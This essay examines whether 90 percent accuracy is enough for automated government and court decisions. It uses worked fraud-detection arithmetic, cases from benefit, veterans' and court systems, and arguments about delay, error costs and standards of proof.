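# Is 90 Percent Accuracy Enough for Automated Legal Decisions?

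## What 90 percent accuracy means for a legal decision

Automated decision-making in government is the use of computers to make official decisions about individuals, or to help officials and judges make them. Benefit agencies use these systems to assess claims and look for overpayments. Immigration authorities use them to handle applications, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend and, more recently, to summarise filings and draft rulings. Some systems apply an agency's existing rules, which programmers have written into code. Others use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. The language models behind today's chatbots are built with machine learning. According to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), US states that face federal penalties for mistakes in food stamp payments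 are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to scan applications before benefits go out.

People who vouch for such a system usually quote its *accuracy*, the share of all its decisions that are correct. A claimant can learn very little from a figure of 90 percent without knowing how common fraud (or whatever else the agency is looking for) is in the caseload, and what the people who measured the accuracy counted as correct.

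### The fraud example

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims and 5 percent of the claimants, or 5,000 people, are committing fraud. That 5 percent is the *base rate*, the share of people in the caseload who truly meet the condition for an adverse decision. An adverse decision, such as a conviction, a debt notice or a denied claim, takes something from a person or refuses them something. Here it is an accusation of fraud. The agency runs every claim through a system that correctly classifies 90 percent of the honest claimants and 90 percent of the fraudulent ones.

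| | Accused | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Honest | 9,500 | 85,500 | 95,000 |
| Total | 14,000 | 86,000 | 100,000 |

The system decides correctly for 4,500 fraudulent and 85,500 honest claimants, which makes 90,000 correct decisions out of 100,000, or 90 percent accuracy. Its accusations against 9,500 honest people are *false positives*, adverse decisions that should have been favourable. Its clearances of 500 fraudsters are *false negatives*, favourable decisions that should have been adverse. "Positive" comes from medical testing and means only that the test result was yes.

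The measure that matters most to an accused claimant is the system's *precision*, the share of adverse decisions that are correct. Of the 14,000 accusations, 4,500 (32 percent) are correct, so 68 percent are wrong even though the system is 90 percent accurate. This happens because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones nineteen to one, so a small error rate among honest claimants produces more accusations than a high success rate among fraudulent ones.

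If a system correctly classifies a share *a* of both fraudulent and honest claimants, and *b* is the base rate of fraud, then its precision, the share of its accusations that are correct, is *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). When *a* is 0.9, accuracy is 90 percent at any base rate, but precision falls from 90 percent when half of claimants are fraudulent to 32 percent when 5 percent are, and to about 8 percent when 1 percent are. At a 5 percent base rate, the system would have to classify about 99.4 percent of each group correctly for 90 percent of its accusations to be correct.

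A system that accused nobody would be more accurate than the one in the table. It would be right about all 95,000 honest claimants and wrong about the 5,000 fraudulent ones, so it would score 95 percent without catching a single fraud. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) give the same warning about predictions of reoffending in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts. If fewer than 5 percent of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is accurate more than 95 percent of the time. They call accuracy a coarse and often misleading measure.

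Low precision is fairly common in practice. In Michigan, an audit found that 93 percent of the fraud flags from the state's automated unemployment system were wrong, according to The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is now testing a machine learning model to choose which claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, its staff should review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, which found that only 21 percent of such reviews turn up a payment error, so about four in five of the claimants reviewed had nothing to correct. The 21 percent figure describes the existing reviews, not the new model's performance, and a review is an inquiry that comes before any penalty.

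Most real systems produce a probability, such as a 65 percent chance that a defendant will reoffend, rather than the yes or no answer assumed so far. Somebody has to choose the *decision threshold*, the probability above which the decision-maker acts against the person. A lower threshold catches more guilty people but also accuses more innocent ones. Suppose the benefit agency raises its threshold, and the system now catches 3,000 of the frauds and accuses 950 honest people. Precision rises to 76 percent and accuracy to 97 percent, but 2,000 fraudsters go undetected instead of 500. The agency has chosen a different mix of mistakes without improving the software, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of threshold as a question of values that data cannot settle.

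*Calibration* is the match between a system's stated confidence and its results. When a well-calibrated system makes predictions with 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent of them are correct. In the fraud example, a well-calibrated system would give the 14,000 accused claimants an average fraud probability of 32 percent, because 32 percent of them are fraudulent. A caseworker who takes "90 percent accurate" to mean that an accused claimant is 90 percent likely to be fraudulent overstates that probability nearly threefold. Calibration alone does not make a system useful, since a program that gave every claimant in the example a 5 percent probability of fraud would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish fraudulent claimants from honest ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies of the risk tools used in criminal courts measure calibration.

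### What counts as a correct decision

The figures in the table depend on knowing who committed fraud. In legal decisions, often nobody knows the truth, so people who measure accuracy have to choose a substitute for it.

In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, the statistician Spencer (2006) distinguishes two senses in which a verdict can be correct. On the "procedural" view, a verdict is correct if it applies the legal standards properly to the evidence. On the "omniscient" view, it is correct if an impartial and rational observer with perfect information would have reached it. If a guilty person is tried on weak evidence, acquittal is correct on the procedural view but wrong on the omniscient one. Spencer remarks that popular notions of justice lean towards the omniscient view. A court, however, can only work with the evidence before it.

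The two scores can also differ widely in benefit law, as an Australian case shows. The Targeted Compliance Framework is the set of rules and the computer system that Australia uses to penalise job seekers who miss required tasks such as appointments and job applications. Until 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel payments to people who persistently missed these tasks without a reasonable excuse. An amendment that year gave officials discretion and required them to consider the person's circumstances first, but nobody updated the computer system to match. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 964 people lost their payments without this consideration and concludes that the cancellations were unlawful. Some of these people might well have lost their payments even if officials had considered their circumstances. An auditor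 who compared outcomes would mark those cases as correct, but one who checked whether the decisions followed the law would mark all 964 as wrong.

When researchers cannot observe the truth, they often measure agreement between qualified people instead. Spencer used 290 US criminal trials from 2000 and 2001 in which the judge had privately noted the verdict he or she would have given. Judge and jury agreed in 77 percent of them, compared with the 62 percent expected by chance. They can agree and both be wrong, so accuracy has to be estimated separately. If judge and jury are each right with probability *p* and err independently, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and an agreement rate of 77 percent implies a *p* of about 87 percent. Independence is a generous assumption because judge and jury hear the same witnesses and the same misleading evidence, so Spencer expects the method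 to overstate how often juries are right. The same trials, with no new facts about any defendant, therefore give a score of 77 percent for agreement and 87 percent for estimated accuracy.

Many machine learning systems are also measured by agreement, though this is not obvious. Their developers train them on past decisions by officials and test them on other past decisions by the same officials. A score of 90 percent means that the system matched the officials nine times in ten, and a match counts as correct even when the officials were wrong. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* adds that a model can match human decisions for reasons that no human would accept. In its example, a program that grades essays by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary may reproduce teachers' marks rather well, because good writers tend to use such words, but it has not assessed whether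 the essay makes sense.

Whether decisions survive appeal is a test closer to legal practice, and its results can differ sharply from those of an agency's own checks. In April 2026 a senior official of the US Department of Veterans Affairs told Congress that decisions on veterans' disability claims were close to 94 percent accurate. That figure comes from a sample of claims, both approved and denied, with each medical condition scored separately. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, an investigation by a newsroom at Arizona State University, reports that in fiscal year 2026 higher-level reviewers at the department sent back 35 percent of the decisions they received, up from about 23 percent in 2021.

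Both numbers can be right. Veterans rarely contest an approval, and those with a badly reasoned denial have the most reason to complain, so contested cases should have a higher error rate than the caseload as a whole. A returned case may also have had the right result. The reviewer may find that the department failed to order a medical examination, and the examination may then not change the denial. But the department tracks these failures to gather evidence only when a veteran appeals, and many never do. Its press secretary attributed the rise in errors to a fourfold increase in appeals. More appeals would explain a larger number of errors, but they do not by themselves explain why reviewers return a larger share of the cases.

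Accuracy looks easier to measure in criminal risk assessment, because the system predicts an event and one can wait to see whether it happens. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose the field for their review partly because a missed court date or a new offence offers a fairly clear benchmark, whereas the legal correctness of an opinion is intrinsically hard to measure. But researchers generally count arrests because they cannot count crimes, and *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that police never observe many crimes and may be selective about whom they arrest for those they do. Defendants kept in jail also have little chance to reoffend in the community, so no one can check the predictions that put them there. Even a flawless forecast would not settle the judge's decision, since judges may also weigh deterrence or retribution.

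### Who decides

The consequences of a given error rate also depend on the system's role in the process. The system may prepare material for a person who decides, propose a decision for a person to sign, or decide by itself, with a person reviewing the case only if somebody complains.

Since December 2021, the veterans' department has used a tool called Automated Decision Support to prepare disability claims. The tool collects a claimant's medical and service records, scans them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary. It also checks whether the file is ready and orders a medical examination if it finds too little evidence. A human rater then decides how severe the condition is, how far military service caused it and what compensation is due. The department plans to use the tool on 90 percent of claims by the end of 2027. One of its technology officials told a House subcommittee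 in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*.

Even if that is so, the summary may still shape the result. KSL describes a 2025 case in which the department denied a veteran's asthma claim without an asthma examination, and the appeals board then found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the veteran's treatment records. Judges also use AI to prepare for cases. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* reports a survey in which more than 60 percent of 112 US federal judges had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work. It also describes a Texas judge, Xavier Rodriguez, who has an AI tool build a timeline of each case before a hearing.

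Since February 2026, half a dozen civil court judges in Los Angeles County have had access to Learned Hand, a program that condenses hundreds of pages of motions and drafts tentative rulings in the judge's own style. *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to court officials, judges must review and edit a draft before they adopt it. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, thinks a proposed ruling will greatly influence a judge who hasn't yet formed a view, and he says the same of proposals from human clerks. His concern applies much less to Judge Rodriguez, who also lets AI draft some rulings, but only after deciding the case.

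Australia's job-seeker system comes closest to deciding alone. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paused several penalties over doubts about their legality, then resumed two of them on 26 October 2026. One is the cancellation of payments to people who fail within four weeks to meet a "reconnection requirement", a step that puts them back in touch with employment services. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) and other welfare groups reported in a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, that the agencies cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in one year before the pause.

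It is harder to establish how much of this the computer now does unaided. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called the underlying IT system "predominately automated" and recorded 45 automated cancellations in 2024 under the power that has now returned. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), a campaign group, states in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* that the resumed rules allow cancellation "without human oversight". In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the head of the department, Duggan, made the restart conditional on system tests, better guidance for decision-makers and extra safeguards. But Duggan raised the government's commitment to human involvement when discussing other penalties, which stay paused until early 2027. The computer probably still does most of the work in the resumed cancellations, though the public record does not prove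 it.

These arrangements overlap. A caseworker who approves every proposal within seconds has left the decision to the machine, even if the caseworker is formally responsible for it. Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A nominal review or routine approval is unlikely to take a decision outside that rule, according to National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*. Lawyers ask whether there was *meaningful human involvement*, that is, whether a person with the information and authority to depart from the system's output took a real part in the decision. By contrast, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes an Australian disability insurance bill of 2026 that provides for computers to make "evaluative determinations", meaning decisions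 that call for discretion or judgement.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

Accuracy measures how often a process fails. Engineers who analyse risk also ask how severe a failure is and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. Williams (2026) applies this scheme to lawyers' AI tools in *From Process to Evidence*. For decisions by public bodies, it also matters whether anyone can undo the harm afterwards.

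The stakes are low when an Australian regulator's computer calculates the fees in its online portal, one of the cases in IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. An overcharge would usually be small, the agency could refund it, and the customer would have a bill to dispute. A 10 percent error rate would be a nuisance and would reflect badly on the regulator.

Cancelling a job seeker's payment is different in every respect. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the scheme, the ordinary payment ranged from about 715 to 837 Australian dollars a fortnight, against a poverty line of 978 dollars for a single adult. People in that position seldom have savings, and the Ombudsman judged that losing the payment can have a "catastrophic" effect. The sum at issue is a poor guide to severity, because a family that misses rent after a wrongful fine suffers far more harm than the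 amount of the fine.

Whether a wrong decision can be reversed depends partly on how soon it is corrected. A government can repay money later, but it cannot give back a tenancy or the months that an innocent person spent in prison. The unlawful Australian cancellations took place between 2022 and 2024, but the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations did not begin inviting compensation claims until October 2026. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires the government to give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before it cuts off their benefits, so that a mistake can be found while they can still pay their rent.

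A person's ability to contest an automated decision depends on whether they know a computer made it, whether they can reach someone by phone, and whether the system can record what they want to say. Australia's information commissioner looked at 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four, or 17 percent, disclosed doing so, as IDM reports. Welfare groups say in the Antipoverty Centre statement that job seekers routinely wait more than three hours for help with an unfair penalty. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an automated home care assessment with a field for foot problems. The applicant was an amputee, so the assessor entered that they had none. A human decision-maker could have taken the amputation into account, but the form had no place to record it. In September 2026 an independent Australian MP introduced a bill that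 would require the federal government to tell people when a decision was automated and would let officials override the decision, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

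## The case for accepting automation that beats the human process

Officials and judges make mistakes too, and they often keep people waiting for months or years. Defenders of automation therefore compare a system with the process it would replace. They argue that a public body may accept 90 percent accuracy if the people who would otherwise decide are right less often, or if they take so long that the delay does more harm than the system's extra mistakes. Spencer estimated that American juries reach the right verdict about 87 percent of the time. If that estimate is correct, juries would fail a rule that required 90 percent accuracy from every decision-maker.

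### Human error as the baseline

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, start with the weaknesses of human decision-makers. People get tired and forget things. They give too much weight to recent and memorable cases, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and judge people differently by race and gender. Committees can make this worse, because members who want consensus keep their doubts to themselves. Coglianese and Lai cite research in which judges' sentences varied with the defendant's race and decisions on disability benefits differed markedly between officials. If the law has one right answer for a case and two officials would decide it differently, at least one of them is wrong.

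Supporters of automation argue that software can make some legal decisions better than people do. They cite a 2018 analysis by Kleinberg and colleagues, which estimated that courts using machine learning for bail decisions could jail up to 42 percent fewer defendants with no change in crime rates. The estimate depends on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if judges had released them, which nobody can observe.

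Coglianese and Lai also expect one program to treat like cases alike across a country, and they think an agency may find it easier to correct a program than to retrain a large staff. But someone has to make the correction, and nobody corrected Australia's job-seeker system after the law changed. A caseworker who misread the new law would have got only their own cases wrong.

Coglianese and Lai recommend automation only under certain conditions. An agency should first have the money and expertise to build and oversee the system, a goal precise enough to express mathematically, plenty of data, and past cases that resemble the ones the system will decide. It should then ask whether the system would improve on current practice, considering the effects on the people it decides about and on society as well as speed, cost and accuracy. They accept that a cheaper but slightly less accurate system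 may be worth having where mistakes are minor. The US Postal Service, for example, might tolerate some extra missorted letters to save a lot of money, but Coglianese and Lai view the same trade very differently when the task is to find safety risks on offshore oil rigs.

Coglianese and Lai see no general obstacle in US constitutional law to accepting automation that outperforms the human process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much procedure the government owes a person by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the government. A system that makes fewer mistakes at lower cost does well on that test. Coglianese and Lai suggest that due process might eventually require agencies to use one.

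*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) extends the reasoning to judges. Volokh would assess a program by its output, regardless of its method. He proposes a contest in which the program and perhaps ten average human performers complete the same tasks, and a panel of experts rates the results without knowing which came from the program. He would accept the program if it did at least as well as the average person in the relevant pool. A program for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges, and one for a trial court would have to match ordinary trial judges. On questions of law, the panel would rate how persuasive each written opinion is. Volokh thinks AI judges would have to write opinions to be credible, because few people would trust a machine that announced only results.

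Volokh would promote programs in stages. They would first draft opinions for human judges, and would gain the power to decide cases only if judges consistently found the drafts persuasive enough to adopt. In 2019 this was a thought experiment, but a program called Learned Hand now drafts rulings for judges in Los Angeles. If the drafts sway the judges, as the county's district attorney fears, how often judges adopt them would be weak evidence for promoting the program. Volokh's main reservation is that somebody might hack an AI judge or exploit a glitch in it, and a glitch in a program that decides every case does more damage than a quirk in one judge.

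Article 22 of Europe's data protection regulation, by contrast, supports a right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq finds no justification for such a right that works in general. One justification Huq considers is accuracy, but the US Supreme Court has avoided recognising a personal right to a true verdict, even for prisoners facing execution. It asks instead whether a process keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all cases. By that standard, accuracy favours whichever decision-maker errs less often overall, which Huq thinks will often be the machine for tasks both can perform. Huq cites a study by Berk and colleagues, which estimated that a machine-learning forecast could cut reoffending among people released after domestic violence charges from 20 percent to 10 percent.

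Huq tentatively proposes a different right, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do, to mean that a tool doesn't rely on flawed training data and otherwise meets common industry standards of performance. Huq says more work is needed to define what due process, privacy and equality require of such a tool. The industry standard compares a tool with other tools, so a tool could meet it and still make more mistakes than the officials it replaced. Anyone who accepts the comparative argument would need to add a test against those officials.

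Huq's proposal is narrower than its name suggests, because it limits machine decisions to high-volume predictions with ample past data, such as welfare determinations and the forecasts that judges use for bail and sentencing. Huq argues that machines are unsuitable for deciding what caused an event or answering any question with an ethical component, which excludes much of what courts decide at trial. Volokh goes much further and defends AI judges and even AI jurors.

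### What waiting costs

Speed is a reason to automate decisions that does not depend on human error, so it can favour a machine even when the machine is less accurate than people. This argument is strongest where the queues are longest.

The Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases in England and Wales before a judge and jury, had 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, more than twice the 38,341 at the end of 2019, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026). HeadTopics' *England Wales Court Backlog Hits Record High With Trials Delayed Past 2030* reports that by early October the courts had provisionally listed 555 trials for 2030. The Victims' Commissioner, Claire Waxman, says that some victims wait nine years between reporting a crime and reaching court. Many victims withdraw their support for the prosecution, so delay also produces wrong outcomes by letting some guilty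 defendants go free.

Tribunals, which hear disputes about matters such as benefits, immigration and employment, are under similar strain. They had 887,000 open cases at the end of June 2026, up 16 percent in a year, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Open cases about social security and child support rose by 63 percent.

India's backlog is far larger. The law minister told parliament in July 2026 that 56.4 million cases were pending, according to Telangana Today's *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts* (2026). In the district and subordinate courts, 81,275 cases were more than 30 years old, as Thyagarajan reports in *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*. The backlog is still growing. In one month last autumn, people filed 4.13 million cases and the courts decided 3.40 million, according to ETV Bharat's *मुकदमेबाजी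 से आम आदमी ही नहीं, सरकार भी त्रस्त* (2026). The minister has acknowledged that witnesses in some of the oldest cases have died. A court that finally hears such a case may well decide it less accurately than it would have at the start.

*The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes US benefit systems that fail when people need them most. States paid 97 percent of unemployment claims on time before the Covid-19 pandemic, but less than 60 percent when applications surged in 2020. Tens of thousands of veterans have died while waiting for the government to approve their applications for care. In 2022, nearly half of food stamp denials were either incorrect or lacked proper notice. Because the food stamp figure includes both kinds of error, it doesn't mean that officials wrongly refused half of those applicants, but it is still a reason to change the process.

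Given these conditions, Martin and colleagues warn against treating a right to opt out of AI as absolute. In 2023 the White House budget office proposed that federal agencies let people opt out "where practicable". Martin and colleagues object to an absolute right partly because "AI review" could include software that only checks whether a form is blank. If many people opted out of even that, the agency would have to run a manual process alongside the automated one, and everyone's claims would take longer.

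Suppose a tool lets each caseworker finish ten claims a day instead of five. If 40 percent of claimants opt out, the average falls to about seven. An office that receives eight claims a day per caseworker could keep up if nobody opted out, but with the opt-outs its queue grows. If staff take claims in order of arrival, people who didn't opt out also wait longer.

Martin and colleagues argue for automation with human oversight. They want scrutiny to increase with a system's autonomy, and they accept that strong protections may suit systems such as Michigan's fraud detector. They also want staff to check a random sample of a system's outputs regularly, so that the agency notices errors and keeps people who know how to do the work.

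### How much delay outweighs an extra mistake

Suppose that an office's staff decide 6 percent of cases wrongly and that each person waits 12 months for a decision. A machine decides 10 percent wrongly but answers within a day. Let *E* be the average harm from a wrong decision and *W* the average harm from one month's wait. The staff then cause harm of 0.06*E* + 12*W* per case, and the machine causes 0.10*E*, if a one-day wait counts as nothing. The two are equal when

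0.04*E* = 12*W*, or *E* = 300*W*.

The machine does less harm overall only if one wrong decision is less than 300 times as bad as a month's wait. In 1,000 cases, it makes 40 more mistakes than the staff but saves 12,000 months of waiting, or 300 months for each extra mistake.

More generally, if people would take *t* months and err at rate *h*, and the machine errs at a higher rate *m*, the break-even ratio of *E* to *W* is *t* / (*m* − *h*). A longer wait or a smaller gap in accuracy favours the machine. If the staff were wrong in 9 percent of cases, the ratio would rise from 300 to 1,200. If they were wrong in 10 percent, perhaps because witnesses had died or evidence had gone missing during the year, the machine would do less harm however serious a mistake was.

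If an unresolved dispute over a £100 debt costs the debtor £2 a month in worry and inconvenience, the break-even cost of a wrong decision is £600. A wrong decision that costs about £100 is well below that, so the quick machine is the better choice. But if the debtor is already short of money and the deduction leads to an eviction, the loss is far more than £600 and the slower office is better.

The answer is the opposite for deportation, even if we assume that delay is very costly. Suppose waiting costs an asylum seeker £1,000 a month in lost earnings and insecurity, 500 times as much as it costs the debtor. The break-even point is then £300,000, and hardly anyone would put so low a value on the harm of wrongly sending someone back to torture or death. Waiting also protects people who can stay in the country until the decision arrives, so its net cost to them may be much less than £1,000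 a month, and someone with a weak claim may even benefit from it.

The case for speed is strongest for people applying for money they don't yet have. An eligible applicant who waits a month goes a month without the payment. If an official wrongly refuses the claim and the error takes two years to correct, the harm is roughly that of a 24-month wait, or more if hardship builds up. For someone who already receives a benefit, there is little case for speed, because payments normally continue while the agency considers whether to cancel it. Delay then does the claimant little harm, but a wrong decision may leave them unable to pay the rent. The same is often true of a debt notice that the agency does not enforce until it has decided. Taxpayers still lose money when the agency is slow to stop payments to people who aren't entitled to them.

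This calculation treats *E* as a single average, but a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant rarely do equal harm. A fuller calculation would use a separate value for each.

### Whether the present office is the right comparison

The 12-month wait in the example depends on the office's current staffing. If the government hired enough people to cut the wait to two months at the same accuracy, the break-even ratio would fall from 300 to 50. For any decision in which a mistake is between 50 and 300 times as bad as a month's wait, the machine would do less harm than the understaffed office but more than a properly staffed one. A government could therefore, intentionally or not, make automation look good by understaffing the office it is compared with.

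This objection fits India well. More than 7,300 district judiciary posts were vacant in November 2026 (Mohanty, 2026, *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India*). S. R. Singh, a retired high court judge, told Mohanty that the government knows retirement dates years ahead but starts looking for a replacement only after the judge has left, and that the process can then take nearly three years. Hindustan Times' *Centre plans evening courts in three states to clear case backlog* reports that the government plans to try evening sittings in three states and has pointed to its power to appoint retired judges, alongside greater use of AI.

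In England, the gap between cases received and cases completed is smaller than the backlog suggests. The Crown Court received 120,693 cases in 2025 and completed 114,490, so completing about 5 percent more would have stopped the queue from growing, though not reduced it. A quarter of its trials that year, up from 16 percent in 2019, were "ineffective", meaning they did not go ahead on the planned day and the court had to list them again. A program that delivers verdicts in a day would not help when a trial cannot start because a barrister or witness is missing.

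Defenders of automation can reply that more money alone will not fix the court backlog. In June 2026 Sarah Sackman, then courts minister, said that record investment and extra sitting days were starting to stabilise the backlog but could not reverse it without structural reform, according to Solicitors Journal's *Court backlog figures show ongoing challenges*. In the same article, Law Society vice president Brett Dixon blames years of government underfunding. The government's most controversial structural reform would have let judges try some cases without a jury. It dropped that plan in October because the legislation would have been complicated and slowed the other reforms, according to Lithgow's *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says* (2026).

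Coglianese and Lai would also point out that training and supervising staff can be costly or ineffective, and that the comparison with automation should include that cost. Volokh argues that a program cheaper and quicker than a judge, even if imperfect, could improve access to justice for poor and middle-class litigants who cannot now afford to bring a case and may otherwise get no decision.

How well these replies work depends on who is choosing. The head of an agency cannot increase its budget, so it makes sense for them to compare the machine with the office as it is. A government that controls both the budget and the rules on automation has to compare the machine with the office it could pay for. Automation also needs money and skilled staff, as Coglianese and Lai recognise in their conditions, and the offices with the worst backlogs may be the least able to provide them.

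When a machine or a larger workforce speeds up one stage of a process, people may still have to wait at the next. The UK government recently sped up first decisions on asylum claims. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the number of people waiting for one fell from 90,812 to 40,168, but the number of asylum appeals in the system rose from 59,925 to 90,341. Jones (2026), in *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high*, thinks the faster first decisions probably caused the rise. The average appeal now takes 72 weeks, and 39 percent of appeals succeed. These figures don't suggest that automation caused the change, but a machine that decides claims in a day could also lengthen the wait for appeals.

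Appeals can also reduce the time that automation saves. If a third of the people in the worked example appealed against the machine's decisions and waited 72 weeks, and nobody appealed against the staff's, the average saving would fall from 12 months to about six and a half. The break-even ratio would fall from 300 to about 160, not counting any mistakes that the appeals corrected.

An agency that automates decisions may give its staff more time for difficult cases, but it may also cut staff, and Coglianese and Lai list a smaller workforce among the gains administrators should look for. They would reply to concerns about such cuts that administrators must also count the effects on the people who use the service. Martin and colleagues likewise want agencies to evaluate the machine and the staff together. An agency that followed this advice would measure the wait from the first application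 to the final decision, including any appeal, and report separately on difficult cases.

The people who gain from speed may also not be the ones who bear the errors. Suppose all the machine's extra mistakes fall on one claimant in five, perhaps people with irregular work histories or incomplete records. The other four-fifths get the same accuracy as before without the wait. For the remaining fifth, the error rate rises from 6 percent to 26 percent, and the break-even ratio drops to 60. A policy that does less harm in total can therefore do more harm to an identifiable group, whose members may already be poorer or less able to complain.

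Huq takes this concern seriously but calls it a problem of equity rather than accuracy, and argues that returning decisions to people does not solve it. Human mistakes can fall on the same disadvantaged groups and may be more frequent. Huq also worries that the state and large companies will capture the gains from machine learning, and doubts that individuals acting separately could prevent this by insisting on human decisions.

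Huq's answer works when the machine makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, but in the worked example it makes more. Of 1,000 claimants, 200 belong to the group that bears the extra errors. The machine decides 52 of their cases wrongly, while the staff would have got 12 wrong. At least 40 of those 52 people would have received a correct decision from the staff, though a year later.

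## The case for setting the error limit by the cost of each mistake

Many lawyers, economists and philosophers think that any limit on error must start from the difference in harm between a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant. They think nobody can judge whether 90 percent accuracy is acceptable without knowing which mistakes make up the other 10 percent. A system that overpays one claimant in ten by a few pounds is as accurate as one that wrongly imprisons one defendant in ten.

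The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces the idea to papers by Kaplan (1968) and Cullison (1969), which applied decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to trials. The idea has had critics almost from the start but still has defenders. Günther (2026) argues in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* that judges should minimise "expected justice costs", roughly the harm of each possible mistake multiplied by its probability.

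### How costs set the threshold

Suppose an official thinks that a claimant has committed fraud with probability *p*. If the official accuses the claimant, there is a 1 − *p* chance of a false positive, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × C(false positive), where C stands for the cost of that kind of mistake. If the official clears the claimant, the expected harm is *p* × C(false negative). Accusing does less expected harm when

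(1 − *p*) × C(false positive) < *p* × C(false negative),

which rearranges to

*p* > C(false positive) / [C(false positive) + C(false negative)].

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, and the official should accuse anyone who is more likely than not to be a fraudster. If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold rises to 75 percent. The threshold can also be very low. A Universal Credit review with a 21 percent chance of finding a payment error is worthwhile if a needless review does less than about a quarter of the harm of a missed error.

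"Cost" here covers every kind of harm, not only money. DeKay (1996) points out in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* that each cost is a difference between two outcomes. The cost of a false accusation is how much worse it is to accuse an honest claimant than to clear them, and the cost of a missed fraud is how much worse it is to clear a fraudster than to accuse them. If accusing a fraudster achieves little, perhaps because the money is gone and the penalty deters nobody, the cost of missing one is low and the agency should rarely accuse.

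The threshold should depend only on the ratio of the harms from the two mistakes. In *Burden of Proof*, an economic analysis of how much evidence courts should require, Kaplow (2012) observes that high stakes usually make both mistakes worse, and that multiplying both harms by the same number doesn't change their ratio. A high threshold makes sense for deporting an asylum seeker because sending a refugee back to torture is far worse than letting an ineligible person stay. The seriousness of the subject alone would not justify it. When a judge decides whether to release someone who may be violent, both mistakes can be terrible, so the right threshold may be far from 90 percent.

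Anyone can also use a system's results to calculate how much worse one kind of mistake must be than the other for the system to be justified. The benefit agency that accused 9,500 honest people to catch 4,500 fraudsters did more good than harm, compared with accusing nobody, only if a missed fraud is at least 2.1 times as bad as a false accusation. When the agency raised its threshold, it spared 8,550 honest claimants and let 1,500 more fraudsters through. That was an improvement unless a missed fraud is more than 5.7 times as bad. In Michigan's unemployment system, 93 percent of fraud flags were wrong. To justify that system, a legislator would have to argue that a missed fraud is about 13 times as bad as a false accusation, which would probably be hard to defend in public.

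### Blackstone's ratio and reasonable doubt

The best-known estimate of the relative harm of the two mistakes comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If this means that convicting one innocent person is as bad as acquitting ten guilty ones, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91 percent.

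A *standard of proof* is the degree of certainty the law requires before a court makes a finding, and it is expressed in words rather than numbers. Most American civil cases require a "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. More serious matters, such as ending a parent's rights over a child, require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". Justice Harlan explained the difference in *In re Winship* (1970) by how serious each kind of mistake is. In an ordinary suit over money, he wrote, wrongly ruling for one side is no more serious than wrongly ruling for the other, but convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

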